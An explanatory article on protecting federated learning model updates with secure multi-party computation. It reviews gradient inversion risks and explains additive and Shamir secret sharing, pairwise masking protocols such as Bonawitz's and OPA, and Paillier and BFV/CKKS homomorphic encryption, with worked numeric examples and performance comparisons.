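# Secure multi-party computation in federated learning: how it protects model updates, and the risk of a single shared key

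## Federated learning, leaking updates and secure computation

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the result. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term in a 2017 paper, and participants have since ranged from smartphones and connected cars to hospitals, banks and insurers.

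Federated learning keeps each party's records local, but the model updates the parties share can still reveal those records. Secure multi-party computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography, lets the parties combine their updates without anyone reading an individual one. How much protection this gives depends partly on who holds the decryption keys, and in many designs a single key can decrypt every party's update.

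### One training round

In federated learning, clients hold data and train a model on it, and a server collects and combines their results. Each round, the server sends the current model to all the clients or a random selection of them. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and sends back an update. The update is either the new parameter values (the weights) or a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. The server averages the updates to produce the new model, and the next round begins. Training stops when the model no longer improves.

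The usual averaging rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives more influence to clients with more data:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the list of weights that client k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total across all clients in the round. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and after local training one parameter is 2 at the first, 1 at the second and 3 at the third. The new value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3. The server repeats this for every other parameter, and there may be billions.

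The server's averaging rule uses only additions and multiplications by known fractions, which makes it easier to compute cryptographically. *SoK*, a review by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues of cryptographic methods for adding up updates, contrasts this averaging with the older idea of training on encrypted data, which requires complex computation on encrypted values.

In FedSGD, a simpler variant, each client computes one gradient on one batch of examples and sends it, whereas in FedAvg a client can take several training steps before replying. Researchers studying attacks mostly focus on FedSGD.

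What the parties need to exchange depends on how the data is divided among them. In horizontal federated learning, clients hold the same columns about different people. For example, two hospitals in different cities might both record age, blood pressure and diagnosis. Each client can train a complete model, so the averaging formula applies unchanged. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns about the same people, as when a bank knows its customers' incomes and an insurer knows the same customers' claims. Neither can compute the model's prediction alone. Each computes the part that its own columns allow, called a partial update, and the parties must combine these before each training step. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, point out that the parties must also cooperate on every later prediction, because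 a vertically trained model stays divided, whereas horizontal training gives every client the whole model.

The number of clients also affects which protocol is practical. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, give the standard distinction between cross-silo and cross-device clients. Cross-silo clients are organisations that stay available throughout training. Cross-device clients are large numbers of phones and other devices, of which only a fraction take part in any round, and some may take part only once. A protocol that waits for every client to answer may suit five hospitals, but it would stall with a million phones.

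### What an update gives away

A gradient is calculated from the training examples, and the server usually has all the other inputs to the calculation, including the model's structure and current weights. In a linear layer, a standard component of neural networks, the gradient is a matrix product with the layer's input as one factor, so it reflects the data fairly directly. Averaging over a batch mixes the contributions of many examples, which makes them harder to tell apart but does not erase them. Reconstructing training examples from an update is called gradient inversion.

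In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a client's training text from a gradient of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google language model with about four billion parameters. The client computed one gradient on a batch of eight passages, each 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The attacker was a server that followed the training rules exactly, knew the model and the length of each passage, and saw the gradient without added noise. Its reconstructions scored 92.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many tokens the recovered and original texts share. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every entry of the gradient lowered the score to 19.4. For a batch with only one passage, the same noise left the score at 71.1, so noise at this level does much less for a client that trains on very little text at a time.

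*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tested an attack on texts longer than sixteen tokens, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens and GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. With 16 reviews mixed into one gradient, a server that also only observed reached 76.4 on ROUGE-L, a stricter measure that takes word order into account, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method. The attack also recovered a substantial part of the text from clients' updates after several local steps, as in FedAvg.

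Results for images are more mixed. Using a server that only observed, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered on average 94.7% of a batch of 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, but 17.5% at a batch size of 256. Their network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and bears little resemblance to the image models people deploy. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested modern architectures under conditions that favoured the attacker, with a batch of one image and a known label. Most of the attempts failed. One model, Swin-T, leaked coarse shapes and colours, while two others returned little more than noise. Small design choices could determine whether a model leaked recognisable content: one version of the ResNet-18 network did, while another of the same size, with the operations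 inside each block in a different order, did not.

These findings are more consistent than they seem. Valadi and colleagues do not consider servers that tamper with the model or attackers that have already learned what the data look like, and they say that their conclusions about images may not apply to other kinds of data. Text used to train language models currently seems more exposed than images. The risk to any particular system is hard to state in advance, and this has practical effects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project did not continue. Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated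 learning, provided that the parties assess its specific risks.

A server that mounts any of these attacks has to be able to read a client's update. Cryptography can take that away.

### Computing together without showing the inputs

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a rare disease they have in total, but none wants to disclose its own number. If they all trusted the same clerk, each could give the clerk its count, and the clerk would announce only the total. MPC protocols make the clerk unnecessary. The parties exchange messages only among themselves and learn the total without revealing their individual counts.

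Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on federated learning*, write secure multi-party computation as y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where each x is one party's private input, f is an agreed function and y is the result. The idea goes back to a puzzle Andrew Yao posed in 1982, about two millionaires who want to find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers compare such a protocol with an imagined trusted clerk who collects the inputs and returns only the result. The protocol is secure if a party can learn nothing from the messages beyond what it could work out from its own input and the result. In federated learning, the inputs are the clients' updates and the function is usually their sum or average. A protocol for this is called secure aggregation.

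Any such guarantee depends on how the parties are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party (many papers say "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. The server in the *TIGER* experiment was semi-honest. A malicious party breaks the protocol. A malicious server might send out a doctored model that makes the updates more revealing, or report a false total, and a malicious client might submit a made-up update to spoil the result. Parties collude when they pool the information they hold, which semi-honest parties can do while still following the protocol.

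The usual security target for secure aggregation, which Mansouri and colleagues call aggregator obliviousness, is that a semi-honest server learns nothing about the clients' updates beyond their sum. If some clients collude with the server by sharing their secrets, it should still learn nothing about the remaining clients' updates beyond the sum of those updates. If nine of ten clients collude, that sum is the tenth client's update. No protocol that reveals the exact total can prevent this, because the nine can subtract their own updates from it.

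Against malicious parties, Mansouri and colleagues also require aggregate integrity. Clients must be able to detect a false total from the server, and if enough clients are honest, dishonest clients must not be able to move the result far from the honest sum. Many protocols provide only semi-honest security, which has lower overhead.

MPC provides input privacy, which means that the messages reveal nothing about an individual input beyond what the result reveals. It does not provide output privacy, which means limiting what the result itself reveals. For example, if only two hospitals add up their cases, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's, however good the protocol is.

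Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note that protecting the exchange in federated learning limits the server to seeing the aggregated update or model, but some or all of the parties still see that aggregate. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) presents an attack in which a client that follows the protocol reconstructs other clients' text from the aggregated updates alone. The usual defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no one person's data can change the result by much. Liu and colleagues count it among the techniques of MPC, but differential privacy limits what a published result reveals, whereas MPC hides the inputs while that result is being computed.

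Secret sharing is one of the two main building blocks for hiding model updates. A client splits each value into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. A threshold number of shares is enough to restore the value, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The value therefore stays hidden unless enough holders collude to reach the threshold.

With homomorphic encryption, each client encrypts its update and the server adds up the ciphertexts without decrypting them. This hides the update from the server and from eavesdroppers, but not from anyone who has the decryption key. If all the clients share that key, any client that obtains another's ciphertext can decrypt the update.

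Secure multi-party computation (MPC) does not require homomorphic encryption, and secret sharing is not one of homomorphic encryption's tools. In the late 1980s, two teams of cryptographers (David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård; Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson) separately showed that parties with private channels between them can compute any function together, with no encryption in the protocol itself, as long as fewer than a third of them misbehave. The survey by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues gets both points wrong. It states that homomorphic encryption "can be regarded as the building blocks of any SMPC protocol" (SMPC is its abbreviation for MPC), and it presents secret sharing as one of the tools that homomorphic encryption supplies. Liu and colleagues list the two as separate techniques, and Mansouri and colleagues put them in opposite categories, reserving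 the term MPC for protocols that use secret sharing.

The error matters because it makes a problem with one family of designs look like a problem with the whole field. A protocol that relies on secret sharing alone has no master decryption key to steal, though it has other overheads and weaknesses.

### From the whole training to the exchange of updates

In principle, the parties could run the entire training under MPC, so that nobody sees an update or any other intermediate value. Researchers have built such systems, but they scale badly. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, the complexity of MPC grows with the number of parties, and a federated task can have a huge number of them, so designers gave up on full protocols and instead protected the communication steps.

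Even a single sum takes a lot of computation and communication to compute securely. In the basic secret-sharing protocols that Mansouri and colleagues compare, each client's computation and traffic grow with the number of clients multiplied by the length of the update. For 100 clients and a model with a million parameters, that is on the order of 100 million numbers per client in every round. Training involves far more than sums, and multiplying two hidden values generally takes extra messages between the parties. Phones that join and drop out during training add to the difficulty.

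The arrangement with less overhead applies no cryptography to local training, because a client training its own copy of the model on its own records needs protection only when something leaves the device. In horizontal federated learning, aggregation is therefore the natural place for cryptography. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the first secure aggregation protocol designed for federated learning in 2017, and Mansouri and colleagues counted 37 cryptographic solutions for the same task a few years later.

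In vertical federated learning, the parties must combine partial updates to train the model, and those updates need protection. Before training starts, the bank and the insurer also need a protocol for finding the customers they have in common without showing each other their full lists. Once the model is in use, the partial predictions need protection too.

Some designs reduce overhead further by encrypting only selected parts of an update. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, cite an estimate that homomorphic encryption increases communication by a factor of 10 to 100, with a similar rise in computation, which is too much for many client devices. With selective encryption, the client encrypts the gradient entries it judges most revealing and sends the rest unencrypted. Attackers can still use the unencrypted entries for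 gradient inversion, so the protection depends on which entries the client encrypts. Gu and colleagues tested several rules for choosing entries, using image and language models, and found that no rule worked best against every attack.

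## Adding updates with secret sharing and masks

In secure aggregation, each client sends data that reveals nothing on its own but adds up to the correct total when combined with the other clients' data. Two main methods do this without any key that decrypts the updates. In secret sharing, each client splits its update into pieces and sends them to several servers. In masking, each client adds random numbers (masks) to its update and sends the result to a single server, and the masks cancel out in the total.

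### Additive sharing

The simplest kind of secret sharing uses arithmetic modulo a fixed number, here 101. Numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again from 0, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 45 gives 4.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 12, 30 and 7, and three servers will add them up. Client A picks two shares at random, 45 and 60, and then chooses 8 as the third so that the shares add up to 113, which is 12 modulo 101. A sends one share to each server, and B and C do the same with their own updates. A real update is a long list of numbers, so each client repeats the procedure for every entry.

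| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 45 | 60 | 8 | 12 |
| Client B | 20 | 77 | 34 | 30 |
| Client C | 91 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Sum of the column | 55 | 41 | 54 | 49 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces only the total. The three totals add up to 150, which is 49 modulo 101, the same as 12 + 30 + 7.

Server 1 learns nothing about the update from the number 45, because A picked that number independently of the update. If servers 1 and 2 combine their shares, they still lack A's third share. Each possible value of that share would give a different update, and all of them are equally likely, so more computing power would not help the servers find the real one.

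Because real updates contain fractions and negative numbers, clients convert each entry to a whole number in an agreed range. The parties choose a modulus larger than any total the clients could reach, since a larger total would wrap round and give the wrong result. The protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses 2³², about 4.3 billion. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DisAgg* that rounding has a negligible effect on the model with a modulus of at least that size. For a weighted average such as FedAvg, each client can multiply its update by its number of training examples and submit that number as an extra entry. Dividing the total of the weighted updates by the total number of examples gives the average.

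### Shamir sharing

Additive sharing needs every share, so if one of the three servers crashes, nobody can recover the total. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a scheme in which any t of n shares are enough. Hosseini, Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, write it as a polynomial:

f(x) = s + b₁x + b₂x² + … + bₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret, p is a prime number and the b values are random. Party 1 receives f(1), party 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. Any t points determine the polynomial, and therefore the secret. With only t − 1 points, every possible secret has a matching polynomial, so those points reveal nothing about it.

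With t = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. To share 12 among three parties modulo 101, a client picks a random slope, say 35, and computes f(1) = 47, f(2) = 82 and f(3) = 117, which is 16 modulo 101. Parties 1 and 2 can together subtract their shares to find the slope, 35, and then compute the secret, f(0) = 47 − 35 = 12. Party 1 alone knows only that f(1) = 47, and for every possible secret there is a line that passes through that point.

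Parties can also add Shamir shares. Suppose a second client shares 30 with a slope of 50, which gives 80, 29 and 79. Party 1 adds its two shares, 47 + 80 = 127, and gets 26 modulo 101. Party 2 adds 82 + 29 = 111 and gets 10. The same recovery rule then gives 2 × 26 − 10 = 42, which is 12 + 30. The parties have reconstructed the sum without reconstructing either update.

### Several servers that must not collude

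Secret sharing handles client dropouts easily. Clients don't set up keys with one another, so the servers can add up the shares from the remaining clients, as long as every server includes the same ones.

The servers may collude. If all three servers in the example pool A's shares, they can add 45 + 60 + 8 modulo 101 and recover A's update, 12. With Shamir sharing, any t servers can recover an update. A higher threshold makes collusion harder but lets fewer servers fail. With five servers and a threshold of three, any two can crash or collude without harm, but three colluding servers can read every client's update. If they have kept the shares from earlier rounds, they can read those updates too, and the clients could not detect this.

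The servers therefore need to belong to organisations with separate interests. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) write in *OPA* that this is logistically complicated to maintain, and that the servers also need a lot of computing power and must store data between rounds.

Long updates are also a problem because each share is as long as the update itself. With additive sharing, a client can send less data by giving all but one of the servers a short random seed, from which each generates its share. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) judged in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that sharing whole updates was unworkable for phones, where data traffic is expensive and dropouts are common.

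For short messages, the multi-server design works at very large scale. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) describes Divvi Up, a service that collects usage statistics from the Firefox browser and other software. Each client splits its measurement into two shares for two servers run by different organisations. The Internet Security Research Group, which provides the service, runs one, and the organisation that wants the statistics can run the other. The servers also check proofs that each measurement has a valid form, without seeing the measurement. In a little over three years, Divvi Up has processed more than 4.5 billion reports, with peaks above 450 million in a week. These are counts and histograms, which are far smaller than a large model's updates.

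### Masks that cancel

The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues designed needs only one server. Each client sends its update once, with masks added.

Every pair of clients agrees on a random number that nobody else knows. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B agree on 40, A and C on 25, and B and C on 60, and the client whose letter comes first does the adding. Modulo 101, the clients send:

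- A: 12 + 40 + 25 = 77
- B: 30 − 40 + 60 = 50
- C: 7 − 25 − 60 = −78, which is 23

The server adds 77, 50 and 23 and gets 150, which is again 49 modulo 101. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server cannot recover 12 from 77 without knowing A's masks.

A mask has to be as long as the update, so exchanging masks directly would mean sending an update-sized list for every pair of clients. The clients exchange short keys instead. Each client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which the server passes on to the others. In Diffie–Hellman key agreement, two clients each combine their own private key with the other's public key and arrive at the same secret. The server sees only the public keys and cannot compute the secret. Each client then turns the secret into a mask using a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short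 seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. The keys take 32 bytes each, however large the model. However, the masks now stay private only if the mathematical problem behind the key agreement stays hard to solve. Additive shares did not depend on this.

The idea of cancelling masks is older than federated learning. Mansouri and colleagues trace the term "secure aggregation" to work on wireless sensor networks in about 2003, and Bonawitz and colleagues describe their protocol as quite similar to a 2011 protocol by Ács and Castelluccia. The newer protocol's main contribution was to work even when phones keep dropping out.

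### When a client drops out

Suppose C's phone loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their masks but before it sends 23. The server adds 77 and 50 and gets 127, which is 26 modulo 101, but A's and B's updates add up to 42. Modulo 101, the difference is 25 + 60, the masks that C's message would have cancelled.

Each client splits its private key into Shamir shares in advance and gives one to every other client. If C drops out, the server collects t shares of C's private key from the remaining clients, reconstructs the key and recomputes the masks 25 and 60. It then subtracts them: 26 − 85 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. If the server instead asked A and B for the masks they share with C, they might also drop out before answering, and each new dropout would require another round of requests.

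This repair creates a new weakness, because C may only have been slow. If its message arrives after the server has recomputed the masks, the server can remove them (23 + 85 = 108) and read C's update, 7. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely reporting that C had dropped out.

To prevent this, each client adds a second, personal mask, generated from its own random seed, and splits that seed into Shamir shares as well. If the personal masks are 10 for A, 33 for B and 50 for C, the clients now send 87, 83 and 73. If all three stay, the server collects shares of the three seeds and subtracts 93 from the total, which leaves 49. If C drops out, the server collects shares of A's and B's seeds and of C's private key. It adds 87 and 83, subtracts the personal masks 10 and 33 and the leftover pairwise masks 25 and 60, and gets 42. If C's 73 arrives late, removing C's pairwise masks gives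 the server only 57, which is C's update plus a personal mask the server does not know.

The protection depends on the other clients giving the server shares of a client's private key or shares of its personal seed, but never both.

The full protocol takes four exchanges between the server and the clients:

1. Each client creates two key pairs, one for the masks and one for encrypting shares, and the server distributes the public keys.
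2. Each client splits its private mask key and its personal seed into shares, encrypts one share of each for every other client, and sends them through the server, which cannot read them.
3. Each client sends its masked update. After a deadline, the server tells the clients whose updates have arrived.
4. The remaining clients send the server seed shares for those who delivered and key shares for those who did not. The server removes the masks and obtains the sum.

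If fewer than t clients respond at any stage, the protocol stops and the server learns no sum at all.

To protect against a server that breaks the rules, Bonawitz and colleagues add a fifth exchange just before the unmasking, in which the clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures. Otherwise the server could give different clients different lists and collect both kinds of share for the same client. The threshold t must also be higher, at more than two thirds of all clients if a dishonest server may collude with up to a third of them. With 1,000 clients, t would be 667. Up to 333 clients could then collude with the server and up to 333 could drop out, and any sum the server learned would still include at least 334 honest clients.

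### What the 2017 protocol cost

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 clients and updates of 2²⁰ (about a million) 16-bit entries, a client's traffic would be 1.73 times that of sending the update unprotected. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, so every masked entry has to be 26 bits long, which alone multiplies the traffic by 1.625. The keys and shares add the rest, about 230 kilobytes per client. Each client exchanges keys and shares with every other, so that part grows with the number of clients, and the factor rises to 3.62 with 16,384 clients. With the same number of clients, it falls to 1.98 when the update has about 17 million entries, because the keys and shares are small by comparison.

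Dropouts affected the server's computing time much more than the traffic. In a simulation with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, the server needed about 5 seconds when no clients dropped out, 181 seconds when 10% did and 414 seconds when 30% did, because it had to regenerate the masks each dropped client shared with every remaining client. These times come from a single-threaded Java prototype, and Bonawitz and colleagues expected a faster pseudorandom generator to reduce them considerably.

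### Fewer partners, fewer rounds

Later protocols first reduced the growth in keys and shares. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, published in 2020 by Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, had each client share masks with a limited set of neighbours instead of everyone, so the computation and traffic per client grew only with powers of the logarithm of the number of clients. The 2026 protocol for clinical EEG data follows this pattern, and when a client drops out, only its neighbours supply shares of its key. LightSecAgg reduced the server's work when clients drop out by letting it recover the combined mask of all the surviving clients in one step, instead of rebuilding the masks of each lost client.

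All these protocols still need clients to stay online for several exchanges, and the slowest client delays the rest. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) points out that, for small connected devices, extra rounds keep the radio on longer and give the device more chances to fail. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou count eight rounds in the 2017 protocol because they treat each direction of an exchange as a separate round.

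Their own protocol, OPA, and *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) each need only one message from each client. Both appeared in 2025 at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference. With a single message per client, a server that could unmask the total alone could also work with a few colluding clients to unmask the totals of different subsets. It could then subtract one total from another, which could reveal individual updates. Both protocols therefore rely on a committee, a small group of parties, typically clients, to help the server remove the masks.

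In OPA, each client generates one mask from a short seed, and the masks do not need to cancel. The generator is chosen so that the sum of several masks equals the mask generated from the sum of their seeds, apart from small rounding errors. The client sends the server its masked update and encrypted Shamir shares of its seed, which the server forwards to the committee. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the server one combined share. The server reconstructs the sum of the seeds, generates the total mask and subtracts it. If a client drops out before sending anything, neither its update nor its seed enters the sums, so the server does not need to correct the total. The committee can also lose members, as long as corrupt and absent members together make up less than a third of it.

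Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou calculate that with 20,000 clients and 50,000 entries, each client in their protocol, OPA, sends 2.36 megabytes. By the 2017 formula, the older protocol would need about 4.7 megabytes of traffic per client here (assuming 16-bit entries), nearly all of it keys and shares. A rival protocol, LERNA, needs 0.91 megabytes per round after a setup that takes about 2 gigabytes. Its total traffic therefore falls below OPA's only after more than 1,300 rounds, and its large fixed committee has to stay available throughout.

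In DisAgg, a protocol by Mehmood and colleagues, clients use no masks. They split the updates themselves into shares for a committee of other clients, drawn at random for each round. The committee members add up the shares and the server combines the results. This is the multi-server scheme with clients in place of the servers. DisAgg hides many entries of the update in one polynomial, so each share is only a fraction of the update's length. The protocol takes three full exchanges per training round, including the exchange of keys, but an ordinary client uploads its update only once.

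Mehmood and colleagues compared DisAgg with OPA for 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, allowing for 10% of clients to drop out and another 10% to collude. They measured computing times on a server-grade machine and estimated network times from typical 5G speeds. Times for clients and committee members are averages per member.

| Seconds per training round | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 50.98 | 14.00 |
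| Client, communication | 6.93 | 13.64 |
| Client, computation | 27.84 | 6.21 |
| Committee member, communication | 1.15 | 3.74 |
| Committee member, computation | 0.17 | 18.83 |
| Server, computation | 211.19 | 8.89 |
| Total | 298.30 | 65.33 |

DisAgg was about 4.6 times as fast as OPA overall, but a phone on its committee computes for 19 seconds, compared with a fraction of a second in OPA. The amount of data is a more serious problem. With a million clients and a million parameters, each committee member would download over 12 gigabytes per round in the fastest configuration, compared with about 32 megabytes in OPA. A larger committee reduces this to about 269 megabytes while keeping DisAgg at least three times as fast, but that is still a lot for a phone. In a test with 100 clients, a tenth of them on 3G, DisAgg was slower than OPA when the server waited for everyone. Treating the 3G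 clients as dropouts made DisAgg faster again, but reduced accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 rounds.

*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the committee's workload in the one-message protocols. According to the paper, the committee's total work grows in proportion to the number of clients in Willow and OPA, but only with the logarithm of that number in WillowFold. The server produces a short proof that it has added the messages correctly, and the committee checks this proof instead of every client's contribution. With 8 million clients, the proof was under 60 kilobytes and took less than a second to check. Hafezi and colleagues also found and closed a gap in the security proof of the original Willow.

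*TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) keeps each client's message the same size however many clients take part. Clients sign their messages, which requires a trusted registry of public keys. Madathil and colleagues argue that Willow and OPA also need this kind of protection, and fall short of full privacy without it, because the server can manipulate what it adds up. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, however, claim that OPA is secure against a malicious server.

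*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the randomness and communication that any mask-and-recover protocol needs when some clients drop out and others collude. It also presents a scheme that adjusts its communication to the dropouts that actually occur, whereas earlier schemes of this type could not take advantage of a round with few dropouts. In the step that removes leftover masks, the new scheme matches the lower bound on communication for almost all the dropout patterns that such a protocol could handle.

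### Who has to be trusted

None of these protocols has a single key that opens every client's update, but in each one some group of parties could collude to open the updates. The size and makeup of that group vary by protocol.

When clients split their updates among several servers, t of the servers can together recover a client's update, and the clients cannot stop them. In the 2017 protocol, the server can do this only if t clients hand over both kinds of share. Without the server, the clients learn nothing about one another's updates, however many of them collude, because only the server receives the masked messages. The clients also create new keys for every round, so even if enough of them collude with the server in one round, the updates from other rounds stay hidden.

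Committees make the group smaller. In OPA the committee holds only shares of the seeds, so even a fully corrupt committee learns nothing unless the server cooperates. In DisAgg the committee holds shares of the updates themselves, so enough colluding members could reconstruct them without the server. To prevent this, Mehmood and colleagues select the committee at random and make it large enough that, with 10% of all clients colluding, the chance of drawing too many of them is below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This assumes that the server draws the committee honestly. Clients who do not trust it to do so need a public source of randomness that it cannot influence.

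The server sees the sum in every one of these protocols, and that can reveal something about the clients too.

### Where masking is in use

Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, report that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation protocols at scale. Their wider use was limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds. One-message protocols are now moving into practice, and the open-source federated learning framework Flower includes one from JPMorgan's research group. According to Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot*, the protocol ran faster than the best method from 2019 in a test on credit card fraud data with only ten clients.

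Google's new system also needs just one message from each phone, and small committees of phones help decrypt the total. Gascón and Raykova describe its use with SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. Developers can use the system to measure how well their safety classifiers perform across many phones without seeing the content on any one phone. The server runs the protocol inside protected hardware, which also lets outsiders verify that it is running the published code. If an attacker breaks into the hardware, the cryptography still hides the individual contributions. Like Divvi Up, the system collects statistics rather than training a model.

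## Adding updates under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute the sum of the updates without being able to read it, whereas masking leaves the server with a readable sum at the end of each round.

### The Paillier scheme

Many early systems used a scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999. It has a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. The owner of the keys chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n and a second number g, for which n + 1 works. To encrypt a whole number m between 0 and n − 1, a client picks a random number r and computes

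Enc(m) = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

With p = 5 and q = 7, n is 35, n² is 1225 and g is 36. Suppose one client encrypts 3 with r = 2 and another encrypts 4 with r = 3:

- Enc(3) = 36³ × 2³⁵ = 683 (mod 1225)
- Enc(4) = 36⁴ × 3³⁵ = 1062 (mod 1225)

To add the two hidden numbers, the server multiplies the ciphertexts: 683 × 1062 = 725,346, which is 146 modulo 1225. The result is a valid encryption of 7 because 36³ × 36⁴ = 36⁷. The random parts also multiply together, giving 6³⁵.

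To decrypt 146, the owner uses the two primes to compute 12, the lowest common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. Raising 146 to the 12th power removes the random part and gives 491 modulo 1225. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 14, which is 12 × 7 modulo 35. Multiplying 14 by 3 cancels the factor of 12, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 1 modulo 35. The result is 42, or 7 modulo 35.

The server can also apply weights. Squaring 683 gives 989 modulo 1225, which encrypts 2 × 3 = 6. The random r prevents the server from recognising repeated values. With r = 3 instead of 2, the number 3 encrypts to 642 instead of 683. Anyone who can factor n can decrypt everything, and 35 is easy to factor. Real systems use an n of 2,048 bits or more, which nobody knows how to factor on an ordinary computer.

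A Paillier ciphertext is a number modulo n², so with a 2,048-bit key it takes 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, while a gradient entry usually takes 4 bytes. In *BatchCrypt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) encrypted 900,000 numbers one by one with such a key, on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. Encryption took 1,153 seconds, decryption took 357 seconds, and the ciphertexts filled 527 megabytes. *BatchCrypt* reports a 64-fold increase in size, counting only the length of the key, but its measurement of nearly 600 bytes per number fits a 128-fold increase better.

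### BFV and CKKS

Newer systems mostly use BFV or CKKS, two schemes named after their inventors' initials. Their security depends on how hard it is to recover a secret from equations that contain small random errors. Unlike factoring, this problem has no known fast solution on a quantum computer. Both schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers together, but averaging does not require this.

*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) presents simplified versions of the two schemes side by side. Every quantity is a polynomial with N whole-number coefficients, where N is typically 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. All arithmetic is modulo a large number Q. The letters e, e₀ and e₁ stand for small random errors, called noise.

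- **Key generation:** The key owner picks a secret key s, whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and a random p₁. The public key consists of p₁ and p₀ = −s·p₁ + e.
- **Encryption:** To encrypt m, a client picks a random u with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 and computes c₀ = Δ·m + u·p₀ + e₀ and c₁ = u·p₁ + e₁. Here Δ is a large scaling factor that lifts the message above the noise.
- **Addition:** The server adds the c₀ parts of two ciphertexts together, and then the c₁ parts.
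- **Decryption:** The key holder computes c₀ + s·c₁. The large terms u·s·p₁ cancel, leaving Δ·m + u·e + e₀ + s·e₁, which is the scaled message plus a little noise.

A toy example with single numbers in place of polynomials shows how this works. Let Q = 1000, Δ = 100, s = −1, p₁ = 271 and e = 2, so that p₀ = 273. One client encrypts 3 with u = 1, e₀ = −1 and e₁ = 3, and gets the pair (572, 274). Another encrypts 4 with u = −1, e₀ = 2 and e₁ = 1, and gets (129, 730). The server adds the pairs modulo 1000 and gets (701, 4). The key holder then computes 701 − 4 = 697.

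The two schemes differ in the last step. In BFV the key holder divides by 100 and rounds to a whole number, which gives exactly 7. In CKKS the key holder skips the rounding and accepts 6.97 as an approximation.

The noise protects the key, because without e anyone could solve p₀ = −s·p₁ for s. With noise and thousands of coefficients, nobody knows an efficient way to recover s, though with a single number an attacker needs at most three guesses. But noise accumulates as the server adds ciphertexts. If each random error in the toy example is at most 3 in size, each ciphertext carries noise of at most 9. The server can add five ciphertexts safely, but with six the noise could exceed 50 and BFV could round to the wrong number. Real parameters leave room for many more clients. In CKKS the noise stays in the decrypted result, where it can also reveal information about the key.

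Packing can store thousands of numbers in one ciphertext because a polynomial has thousands of coefficients. One addition then adds all the numbers. In general use, a BFV ciphertext holds N numbers, where N is the number of coefficients, and a CKKS ciphertext holds N/2. CKKS with N = 8,192 therefore packs 4,096 parameters into each ciphertext.

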